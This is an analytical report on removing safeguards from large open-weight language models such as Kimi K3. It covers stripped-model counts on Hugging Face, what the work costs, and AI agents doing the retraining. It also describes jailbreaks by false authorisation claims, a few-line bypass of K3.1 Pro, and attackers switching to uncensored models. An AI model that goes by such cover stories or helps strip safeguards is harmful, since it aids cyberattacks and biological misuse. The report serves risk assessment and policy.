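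In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried labels meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware, or about 2.4 for each original.

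Stripping models and compressing them are mostly done by different people. Only 24 percent of those who stripped models also published compressed versions. Other people made about 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 originals. Someone who strips a model can therefore upload it in an inconvenient form and leave the compression to others, including one account that takes public requests.

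Automation has also increased the supply of models stripped of their safeguards. 10a Labs found that the number of original stripped models published rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a simple tool for removing safeguards came out in late 2025. The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

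That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. If each download were a different user, a $50,000 job would cost about $13 per user. But the download figures are the developer's own, and they don't count distinct users. One person may try dozens of models, and a program may download the same file every time it starts. The number of users per model could be far lower, though even 100 users would bring the cost down to $500 each.

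An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered more kinds of model. It traced links between models and the data used to train them, and identified 11,598 models without proper safeguards. The team tested a random sample of 84 and found that all were uncensored, which is better evidence than relying on labels. However, the total includes models that never had safeguards. The paper's most striking figure, over 19 million downloads, belongs to one of these, so it doesn't measure demand for copies with their safeguards removed.

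Most of this evidence also concerns models much smaller than Kimi K3. 10a Labs found that 41 percent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a laptop or a home graphics card. Stripping the safeguards from such a model costs a few dollars at most, so it's unsurprising that hobbyists give the results away, but it's less certain that they would do the same with $50,000 of work.

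By November 2026, Stokel-Walker had found several stripped versions of a larger model, GLM-5.3. One uploader reported that their version refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The same uploader was advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, a later release in the K3 series. The advertisement doesn't prove that the copy works, but it suggests that at least one person was willing to try at that scale and share the result.

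An attacker who downloads a very large open model doesn't have to train it but still has to pay to run it. The download is easy enough, since K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder, because the working setup described earlier needs sixteen H200 chips, which cost $48 an hour at $3 each. Compression doesn't help much. Moonshot already publishes K3 in compressed form, and even at 2 bits per weight it would take up 700 GB, whereas a model with 8 billion weights takes up only about 4 GB at 4 bits per weight.

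### Paying a company to run it

How easily people can run a stripped model seems to affect its use more than how many such models exist. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. The growth sped up before the automated removal tool came out, and coincided with improvements to a service that lets people download and run a model with a single command. About a quarter of the programs were explicitly malicious, and the rest had both legitimate and harmful uses.

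For the largest models, a company can offer the same convenience by running the model on its own chips. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed in September 2026, about a month after the original came out. The company advertises it for offensive hacking and security testing that other models refuse to do. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), customers can't download the altered weights, so they send their requests to the company's servers. They don't need data-centre hardware, training software or knowledge of how to remove safeguards.

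Because the company keeps the weights private, it can limit what its models produce, keep records and cut off customers. It could do none of this once somebody had downloaded a copy. The company told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. But each company chooses its own limits, and a less scrupulous one could impose none. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

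Selling access also gives companies a reason to pay for the engineering. 10a Labs describes another commercial service that commissioned a stripped model with 24 billion weights from an established producer. The service sells a product of this kind for $0.20 per million input tokens. Other people published 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model, so work that a company pays for can later become free to everyone.

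A rough calculation suggests that the same business could work with a much larger model. At the rent assumed earlier, a machine that can run Kimi K2 Thinking costs $24 an hour, or $17,280 for 30 days, which is about $17 each if 1,000 occasional users share it. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications built on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If half of them paid, the application would take in about $140,000 a month, enough to cover a $50,000 stripping job and five such machines in the first month. Five machines might not be enough for 7,000 heavy users, but the cost of the engineering clearly wouldn't stop the business.

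### What hosts forbid and what they remove

Anyone who shares a stripped model openly needs somewhere to store it, and the host can delete it. Hugging Face's rules would allow this. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as archived by ConductAtlas, bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to computer systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. It also requires uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk that their models could produce child sexual abuse material or material that supports terrorism. Penalties include removal of content and closure of accounts.

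Deciding what a stripped model was designed for is difficult. A model that refuses nothing will write malicious code on request, but its maker can say it was built to answer every question and that hacking is only one use. ConductAtlas interprets one clause as letting Hugging Face act case by case against models outside the listed categories, although the clause sets no criteria for doing so.

Hugging Face acts on such uploads only after users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, which might discourage some people from reporting. When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, or requiring people to request access.

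In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a stripped GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that a month later the same uploader still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other people marketed for attacks also remained, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

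Hugging Face has its own reasons to value models that refuse less. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, leading American models declined to help the company investigate, so it used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious files during an attack. This is a good argument for letting defenders use open-weight models with fewer refusals, but a weaker one for letting them use models whose safeguards have been removed, since Axios doesn't mention any change to GLM-5.2's safeguards.

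GitHub hosts some of the tools for removing safeguards. According to The Irish Times, it told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. Under that rule, a removal tool can probably stay up as long as its developer doesn't promote it for a particular attack.

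Stricter enforcement would probably reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone access to models already stripped of them. In a roughly comparable case, the sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 image models made to imitate real people after changing its rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. If the headline figure is right, about a tenth reappeared there. Others may have gone to sites that nobody checked, but the ban probably made many harder to find.

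Compressed versions make stripped language models more convenient to use, and 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52 percent of those on Hugging Face. One account, responsible for 11 percent, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. Closing such accounts could make stripped models less convenient for a while, although others could easily automate their work.

Deleting an original does much less, because copies survive under other accounts and on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had already spread to five other leading platforms. According to Michigan Public, the developer of the removal tool is also working to keep it available if sites start taking stripped models down.

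Very large models should be easier to suppress because fewer people can store them or afford to send them to others. A full copy of K3 takes up almost 400 times as much space as a compressed model with 8 billion weights. But someone who strips a model through adapter training only has to share the adapter. The 10-billion-weight adapter imagined earlier for K2 Thinking would be a 20 GB file at 2 bytes per weight, and users could download the other 594 GB from Moonshot's official release.

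Hosts have more control when they run a model themselves, but they don't always use it. Hugging Face's Spaces are free demonstrations that let people use a model in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design*, an AI Forensics audit concerned with sexual images made without consent, found almost no safeguards on them. Hugging Face could have screened requests there without recalling any downloaded files.

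### Can a training service recognise a harmful job?

A cloud company that rents out chips knows who is paying but may never look at what the customer runs. A hosted training service has to receive the training data, so it has a better chance of spotting an attempt to remove safeguards. Some services screen the data, but the FAR.AI researchers got past the screening for an average of $50 per job.

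Screening also has to find a few harmful jobs among many ordinary ones. Suppose a service handles 100,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are harmful, and a good filter catches 90 percent of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Staff then have to review 90 harmful jobs and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged jobs are harmful. Ten harmful jobs still get through. If a customer has a 90 percent chance of being caught on each attempt, independently of the others, they have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

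A filter that stops 90 percent of attempts is much less adequate here than it would be for most kinds of fraud, because one customer who gets through can share the result with everyone. The maker of the joke-writing adapter trained it on Tinker and then published it, which shows that customers can take their work with them. A service could instead keep every adapter on its own servers, so that a harmful job it missed would help only the customer who ran it. But this would put off the many companies that use open-weight models because they want to control their own copy.

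A service could also test the trained model rather than the data, by sending it dangerous requests and checking whether it refuses fewer than before. This should catch an attacker whose examples look harmless. It would also flag innocent customers, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safeguards too, as Qi and colleagues found. Some customers want fewer refusals for good reasons. Security researchers may need a model that will analyse malware, and a terrorism expert in the NPR story that Michigan Public carried said police might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks.

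Even perfect screening by training services would miss the many people who never use one. According to Michigan Public, a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found that most models on Hugging Face that have been stripped of their safeguards were made by editing the weights directly, which a person can do on their own or rented chips.

Screening could matter more when an attacker wants to teach a very large model a new skill, since that does require training, and a hosted service is often the easiest way to do it. But such a job can look ordinary. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker might send the same corrected laboratory procedures, so the service would have to find out who the customer is and how they plan to use the model.

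## Can AI agents do the engineering instead?

AI agents can already do much of the engineering on small models, for a few dollars an hour. An agent is a language model that runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next, often for hours without help. But agents don't provide chips or dangerous expert data. Nearly all the measurements also come from agents working on models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

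### Which parts of the work could agents take over?

Most of the labour described so far went into debugging. Nous Research spent weeks tracing slow transfers and wrong gradients, and Workshop Labs had to build its own training stack before it could train Kimi K2 Thinking at a useful speed. This kind of work suits an AI agent, which can try a fix, run the program and check whether the fault is gone. Faults that produce no error message are harder, but engineers often find them by comparing the outputs of two programs, which an agent can also do.

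Choosing what to try next is a separate skill, and bad choices waste chip time. Inexperience accounted for almost three quarters of the chip-hours in Anthropic's first attempt to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. Someone also has to watch long runs, restart them after a crash and notice when the model has stopped improving, all of which an agent can do overnight.

Agents help much less with the other obstacles. They can write training examples, but someone who wants to teach a model dangerous biology still needs an expert to check them.

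### Post-training a small model without help

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can post-train a model on their own. Each agent gets a model that has only been pre-trained, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test, but no starter code or training data. The benchmark uses four models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights and seven tests, ranging from school arithmetic to health advice. On the combined score, the models get 7.5 percent before post-training, and the versions post-trained by their developers get 51.1 percent. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 percent.

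One log that Rank and colleagues published shows an agent dealing with ordinary engineering trouble. Claude Opus 4.5 had to train one of Google's small models to write code. Its first training run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38 percent complete. The agent cut the dataset to about a tenth of its size and ran the training again. The trained model then failed to load because a file was missing, so the agent worked out which one and downloaded it. The final model solved 37 percent of the test problems, up from none. The job took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent, plus up to $30 for the chip.

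Scores have risen since then. The table combines the March results with later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026) and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's makers tightened its rules against cheating in July, but the two versions seem roughly comparable, since GPT-5.4 scored 20.2 percent before the change and 19.0 percent after it.

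| Model behind the agent | Open weights | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, March version | Yes | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March version | No | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 27.2 |
| Qwen3.6 with 35 billion weights, after special training | Yes | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 31.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer set-up | Yes | 39.0 |

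The two GLM-5.2 results differ only in the software around the model. TrainExplorer gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers and makes it change one part of the training at a time, so it can tell which change helped. The table leaves out the newest closed models, which may do better.

Agents do best when the task is narrow. *TrainExplorer* reports that the agents' models averaged 92 percent on a test of calling other programs in the correct format, compared with 85 percent for the developers' versions. In competition mathematics, the agents' models reached only 11 percent, compared with 29 percent for the developers' versions. Gao and colleagues found that an agent's early gains typically come from correcting the format of the training data and the answers. Agents seem better at changing how a model responds than at teaching it a difficult skill. Removing refusals is mostly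 a matter of changing how a model responds, and its results are easy to measure.

Gao and colleagues also taught a fairly small open model, the 35-billion-weight Qwen, to do this work, using 324 recorded sessions of stronger agents post-training models. Before this training, Qwen completed a working training run in only 15 of the benchmark's 28 combinations of model and test. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and in 26 it improved the score of the model it was training. The team used a weaker chip than the official rules require and gave the agents extra guidance, so Qwen's score of 30.0 percent isn't strictly comparable with the official scores. The rise in completed runs matters more here, because failed runs are a large part of engineering friction.

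### Choosing experiments

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on research as well as engineering. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one H200, and saw its scores before trying again. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

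The agents' best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models with up to 14 billion weights. On deception, the best method closed 82 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Anthropic's summary of the study gives 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for human researchers.

The human figure comes from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each problem, so the comparison mainly shows how much an agent gains from making many attempts. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour and estimated that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, counting only its own computing.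 In an earlier experiment, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent research, or $22 an hour including model training.

These agents were making models safer. Someone with the opposite aim would need the same skills in preparing data, running the training and measuring the result.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with people by letting both sides learn from their results. In the study, 24 experts and 20 AI models chose experiments on eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best expert on each problem, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282.

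The problems in this test had clear, fast scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by half or more, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The strongest experts repeated experiments to check whether an improvement was luck, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. Judging research without running it is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

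These weaknesses matter little for removing refusals, which is easy to score, and much more for teaching a model dangerous biology, which isn't.

### A weekend with a biological model

The most direct evidence about misuse comes from a small experiment that GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published in April 2026. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black studied Evo 2, an open-weight model that works on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be bad at predicting or designing them. Black and others had already shown that further training could restore part of this ability.

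Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tried to repeat that result with the coding agent Claude Code. The attempt took one weekend and about $760, mostly for chips, whereas Black, an expert, had needed several weeks. The agent did most of the technical work and never refused or asked what it was for. It also made mistakes, one of which wasted an eight-hour run. Lukosiute did not understand one of the later faults, but the agent fixed it after several attempts.

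The retrained model was clearly better at predicting the viruses in its training data. Its improvement on other viruses was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment had no control group, and Lukosiute had access to published training code that didn't exist when Black did the original work. She was a professional AI engineer, so the experiment doesn't show what a complete beginner could do. Righetti and colleagues think the result adds little danger in itself, because other public models already do better on some tasks relevant to misuse.

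They argue that agents can help people use biological models, remove the models' safeguards and eventually build new ones, so protections that "assume 'coding is hard' may have a limited shelf life". They think a shortage of biological data may hold people back, but are unsure how much. They also want developers to check who is using the most powerful biological models.

### From a skill barrier to a money barrier

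If an agent can do all the engineering, an attacker needs no expertise, only enough money for chips and the agent. Tamper resistance then only raises the chip bill, by requiring more training steps. The strongest safeguard described earlier, filtering the training data, withstood about $200 of computing on a small model.

In the invented example from the start, an engineer at $100 an hour needed ten attempts of fifteen hours each to train a trillion-parameter model with poor software. The second column shows the costs if an agent at $4 an hour replaces the engineer, and the third shows them if the agent also succeeds only half as often.

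| Part of the cost | Engineer | Agent | Agent that succeeds half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the successful run | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Computing for failed attempts | $3,600 | $3,600 | $7,600 |
| Labour or agent fees | $15,000 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Training data | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Serving | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Total | $22,400 | $8,000 | $12,600 |

The agent would remain cheaper than the engineer as long as at least one run in 41 worked. With an agent as good as the engineer, chips make up 80 percent of the total cost, compared with less than 30 percent when the engineer does the work. The saving is useful but limited, because failed runs still cost money.

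An attacker who lacks the engineering skill can use an agent instead of an accomplice, who might refuse or go to the police. This may matter more than the price.

### Would the agent refuse?

A company that runs a closed agent can see what its customers ask for, and some agents refuse requests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight problems that Jaffe and Sherburn set, though all eight were legitimate research.

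Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a safeguard that covers some of this engineering. Software checks requests for signs of frontier model development, including work on the systems that spread training over many chips. In Anthropic's apps, such requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Programs that call Fable directly get a refusal unless the programmer has set up a substitute model. The safeguard is meant to avoid helping rival developers build powerful systems without adequate protections, but it could also slow down someone who wants a new training stack for a trillion-parameter model.

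This is a limited obstacle, because the agents that Chen and colleagues used also ran on Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says the checks should not affect the vast majority of AI development, which probably includes most ordinary fine-tuning. Stricter checks would annoy many legitimate customers. Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests.

Most of the engineering work contains nothing for a monitor to flag. A request to fix a wrong gradient looks the same whether it comes from a hospital or a criminal, and it doesn't reveal what data the model will later be trained on. Claude Code did not object even when the data was openly about dangerous viruses.

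People can run an open agent on their own chips without being monitored. On PostTrainBench, Kimi K3 scored within about a point of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was already selling seven weeks before K3's weights came out. Kimi K2 Thinking, released less than nine months before K3, had done no better than leaving the benchmark's models untrained. Open agents still trail the newest closed ones by some months, but this engineering work may not require the newest agents.

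Running K3 privately as an agent takes about sixteen H200 chips, or $48 an hour at the rent assumed earlier. The 35-billion-weight Qwen needs only about 70 GB for its weights, which fits on one chip.

### Does this carry over to trillion-parameter models?

The largest model in PostTrainBench has 4 billion weights, one seven-hundredth as many as K3, and the largest in Chen and colleagues' main tests has 14 billion. TasteVal gave each attempt a single chip. These agents therefore did not face two problems that cause much of the difficulty with the largest models: spreading thousands of experts over several machines and training weights in an awkward compressed format.

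The one result from a much larger model comes from Chen and colleagues, who had agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the same ten behaviours. This suggests that agents can choose data and methods for a very large model. But Anthropic already had software for training its own models, so the test is little evidence of whether an agent could build that software.

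Agents also rely on trial and error, which becomes expensive with a large model. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made 522 training attempts over 28 tasks, about 19 per task, and only about a fifth of them improved the result. On one chip at $3 an hour, ten hours of such attempts cost $30. At the same hourly price, 19 runs like the one LMSYS did on K3, which used 64 chips for twelve hours, would cost about $44,000.

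Nineteen of Fireworks' small K3 runs would cost about $1,200, and the customer would not have to repair a training stack. An agent is therefore most useful to an unskilled attacker when a hosted service has already done the large-scale engineering, though the service could still refuse the job. Without such a service, the agent has to find the faults in the training stack using rented data-centre chips, which cost almost $200 an hour for a cluster the size of LMSYS's.

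## How much misuse does the difficulty prevent today?

The difficulty of training and running very large open models probably prevents only a small share of misuse today. People can't run the largest ones on home hardware, and training or running them can use up much of a small group's budget. Criminal businesses and states can afford to overcome the difficulty, and many attackers don't need to, because they can get help from closed models or unmodified open ones.

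### What does it cost to run Kimi K3?

Someone who wants to use K3 privately first has to download 1.56 TB. The day after the weights came out, the cloud company Hyperstack put a copy on each of four machines in about 32 minutes (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026).

The user then needs enough chips to hold the model. vLLM recommends eight of Nvidia's B300s, though it warns that K3 barely fits on them, or at least sixteen of the older B200s. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud service, rents out machines with eight B300s. Hyperstack used 32 H100s, which are older still and hold 80 GB each. Its cluster was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the engineers started the software, and the company published its instructions for customers.

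Thunder Compute (2026) found that renting one B300 in October cost between $7.10 and $17.80 an hour. AWS was the most expensive, and Vantage's *p6-b300.48xlarge* lists AWS's eight-chip machine at $142.42 an hour. The same machine costs $21.19 an hour as spare capacity, which AWS can take back when other customers want it. Hyperstack's price is also for spare capacity. The H200 row uses the $3 per chip assumed earlier.

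| Chips that can run K3 | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days | Hours for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, AWS spare capacity | $21 | $15,300 | 472 |
| 16 H200s at $3 each | $48 | $34,600 | 208 |
| 8 B300s at the lowest ordinary price | $57 | $40,900 | 176 |
| 32 H100s, Hyperstack spare capacity | $64 | $46,100 | 156 |
| 8 B300s, AWS ordinary price | $142 | $102,500 | 70 |

One person would waste most of this capacity. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on sixteen GB300s, and 370 with a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead. If those chips rented for the lowest B300 price, a million tokens would cost between $85 and $267. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on its release day, most of them charging $15 per million output tokens. Running the model privately would therefore cost a lone user roughly 6 to 18 times as much, although running many requests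 at once would reduce the difference.

The main obstacle to an attacker setting up a private copy of K3 is therefore the cost of renting hardware, which supports Adam Hadley's description of the model's size as "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

### What if the model hardly refuses?

A July 2026 test of K3 by two government bodies, UK AISI and the US CAISI, shows what an attacker could get from the model without changing it. They had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

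The network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders, K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. The testers also gave K3 its initial access. They concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody has given it access.

K3 did worse on a test of turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models did that for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

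Each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. At the usual hosted prices, an attempt that used them all would cost between $300, if every token were input, and $1,500, if every token were output. With one success in ten such attempts, a completed attack would cost between $3,000 and $15,000. An expert at $100 an hour would charge $2,000 for the same work. K3 therefore didn't save money for anyone who already had such an expert, but it was of some use to people who didn't.

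K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, collected similar impressions from users who had seen no safeguards in biology or hacking, though these were anecdotes from the first days of access.

The difficulty of removing a model's refusals prevents little misuse if the model rarely refuses. Removing refusals can only change the answers to requests that the model would otherwise have refused, so the difficulty can't prevent misuse in more than that share of requests. The share seems to be close to zero for hacking with K3. It was 36 percent for GLM-5.3, which often helped Anthropic's testers once they gave it a false cover story.

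Moonshot took more care with its next release, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and announced this before publishing the weights. An attacker would have to train the model to regain whatever ability it lost.

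Plenty of ability remained, however. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Claude, a leading closed model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it difficult to retrain, but its safeguards can be bypassed without any training. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with an attack, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent of requests when the safeguards were bypassed. An attacker who knows how to do this has almost nothing to gain from malicious fine-tuning, except adding skills to the model.

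### Which attackers does it stop?

The obstacle that matters most depends on the attacker's resources and aims.

| Attacker | Could they run K3 privately? | What limits them most |
|---|---|---|
| Person with home hardware | Not usefully | Hardware |
| Small group with $10,000 | For about a week | Engineering, or serving if they find a stripped copy; data for new biological skills |
| Criminal business | Yes | Committing the crime and getting away with it |
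| State | Yes | The harmful act itself |

A home graphics card with 24 GB of memory holds about 1.5 percent of K3. A home computer could keep the model on a fast disk and read the experts as it needs them. Each token uses about 25 GB of expert weights, which take over three and a half seconds to read at 7 GB a second. A thousand tokens would take about an hour, and the millions that an automated attack uses would take months. Training the model would be even harder, because it needs more memory than running it.

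This person can still download a small stripped model or pay a few dollars to use K3 through a host. For them, size mostly prevents using the best open models privately. Their own lack of skill may limit them more. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how the security group Cisco Talos studied logs of what attackers had typed into AI tools. Novices could produce working malware, but it did little and they struggled to improve it. Skilled users got far more from similar tools.

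Engineering matters most to the group with $10,000. If the model they want refuses their requests and nobody has shared a stripped copy, they have to remove the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's first attempt on GLM-5.3 used $4,400 of chip time. After spending that much, the group could run K3 for about 99 hours at $57 an hour, compared with 176 hours if they could download a stripped copy. A few failed runs could use up the rest of the money.

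That is enough for a short hacking campaign but not for sustained use. A group that wants to teach the model dangerous biology probably couldn't afford the training data, and would still have to do the laboratory work.

A criminal business can treat these sums as ordinary costs. About 2,050 occasional users paying $19.99 a month each would cover the rent of eight B300s, and removing the safeguards would cost less than the first month's rent. The business is still limited, as it was before AI, by the need to find victims or customers, collect the money and avoid arrest.

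Some of these businesses resell access to somebody else's model, which is cheaper than running a large one and doesn't require a training stack or data-centre chips. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports that a subscription chatbot advertised to criminals was reselling access to Grok, a commercial model, with its safeguards bypassed. The seller had a public price list and took payment in cryptocurrency. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, describes another subscription service, found by the security company Sophos, that can write malware.

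A state can rent or buy the hardware, employ engineers and collect secret training data. It may also have closed models of its own. The difficulty of training K3 might delay a state planning an attack by days or weeks, which is unlikely to change whether the attack happens. The state still has to decide that the attack is worth the risk of retaliation, and if it uses biological or chemical weapons, it has to produce and deliver them.

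### Do terrorists want such a model?

Sceptics think terrorists are unlikely to use advanced AI in the ways people fear. Hadley sets out a version of this argument that Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin made earlier in 2026. They hold that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many of the predicted threats come from imagining the worst case. Terrorists have usually chosen tools that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use and easy to adapt, and a cluster of data-centre chips has none of these qualities.

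Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. In his view, a stripped frontier model on private hardware is exactly the kind of tool the sceptics describe. It is cheap and simple, and it is hard to detect because there is no account, no log and no company that can cut off the user.

His reply works better for small models than for K3. A stripped model with 8 billion weights is cheap and private but much less capable. A stripped K3 on rented chips costs about $57 an hour and leaves a record with the cloud company. A stripped K3 hosted by someone else could be cheap, but the user would have an account and the host could read every message. The difficulty of running very large models currently prevents anyone from getting frontier ability, low cost and complete privacy together, which may be the most useful protection that size still gives.

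Hadley also answers the objection that terrorists could find the same information with a search engine. His organisation tested 27 models with harmful requests and compared their answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. He worries most about isolated people who radicalise on their own, because a model's steady encouragement and small corrections may add up over a long conversation.

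The same test also weakens the case that misusers need large stripped models. Of the 27 models, 25 still had their safeguards, yet about a third of all answers gave real help. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised the compliance rate from 17 to 42 percent. Someone who can get help by rewording a question has little reason to rent eight B300s for a large stripped model.

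### What have attackers used so far?

None of the best-documented attacks clearly involved a stripped copy of a model as large as K3. The closest case comes from *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis. One person in Taiwan built a system of twelve AI agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations, including banks, universities and emergency services, in eleven countries. Acronis confirmed that the operator had broken into universities and emergency service providers and stolen personal and medical data.

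The operator wanted to use commercial models for the whole job. These models helped build the system but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures about the law. The operator then switched to models with their safeguards removed, running on local hardware. These models were less effective, and the hardware had too little computing power. The agents made mistakes, produced more material than one person could handle and overlooked some valuable targets.

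This case is the best evidence that the difficulty prevents some misuse. Refusals pushed the attacker away from capable models, and limited hardware then ruled out a capable replacement. The protection was partial, since the attacker still stole medical data. It also depended on how persistent the attacker was. Acronis notes that several models asked for proof that the work was legal, and that nobody knows how they would have responded to a forged letter.

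Other attackers had more success with excuses. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on attacks between May and August. The groups mostly used Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models, and often got past the safeguards by saying they were doing authorised security tests. Their victims included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. Two of the groups had little technical skill but still broke into several targets.

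Biasini reports the same pattern in the Talos logs. Most attackers used no sophisticated tricks and simply told the model they had permission. In one case the model refused, and the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Switching takes a few minutes if a suitable model is already available.

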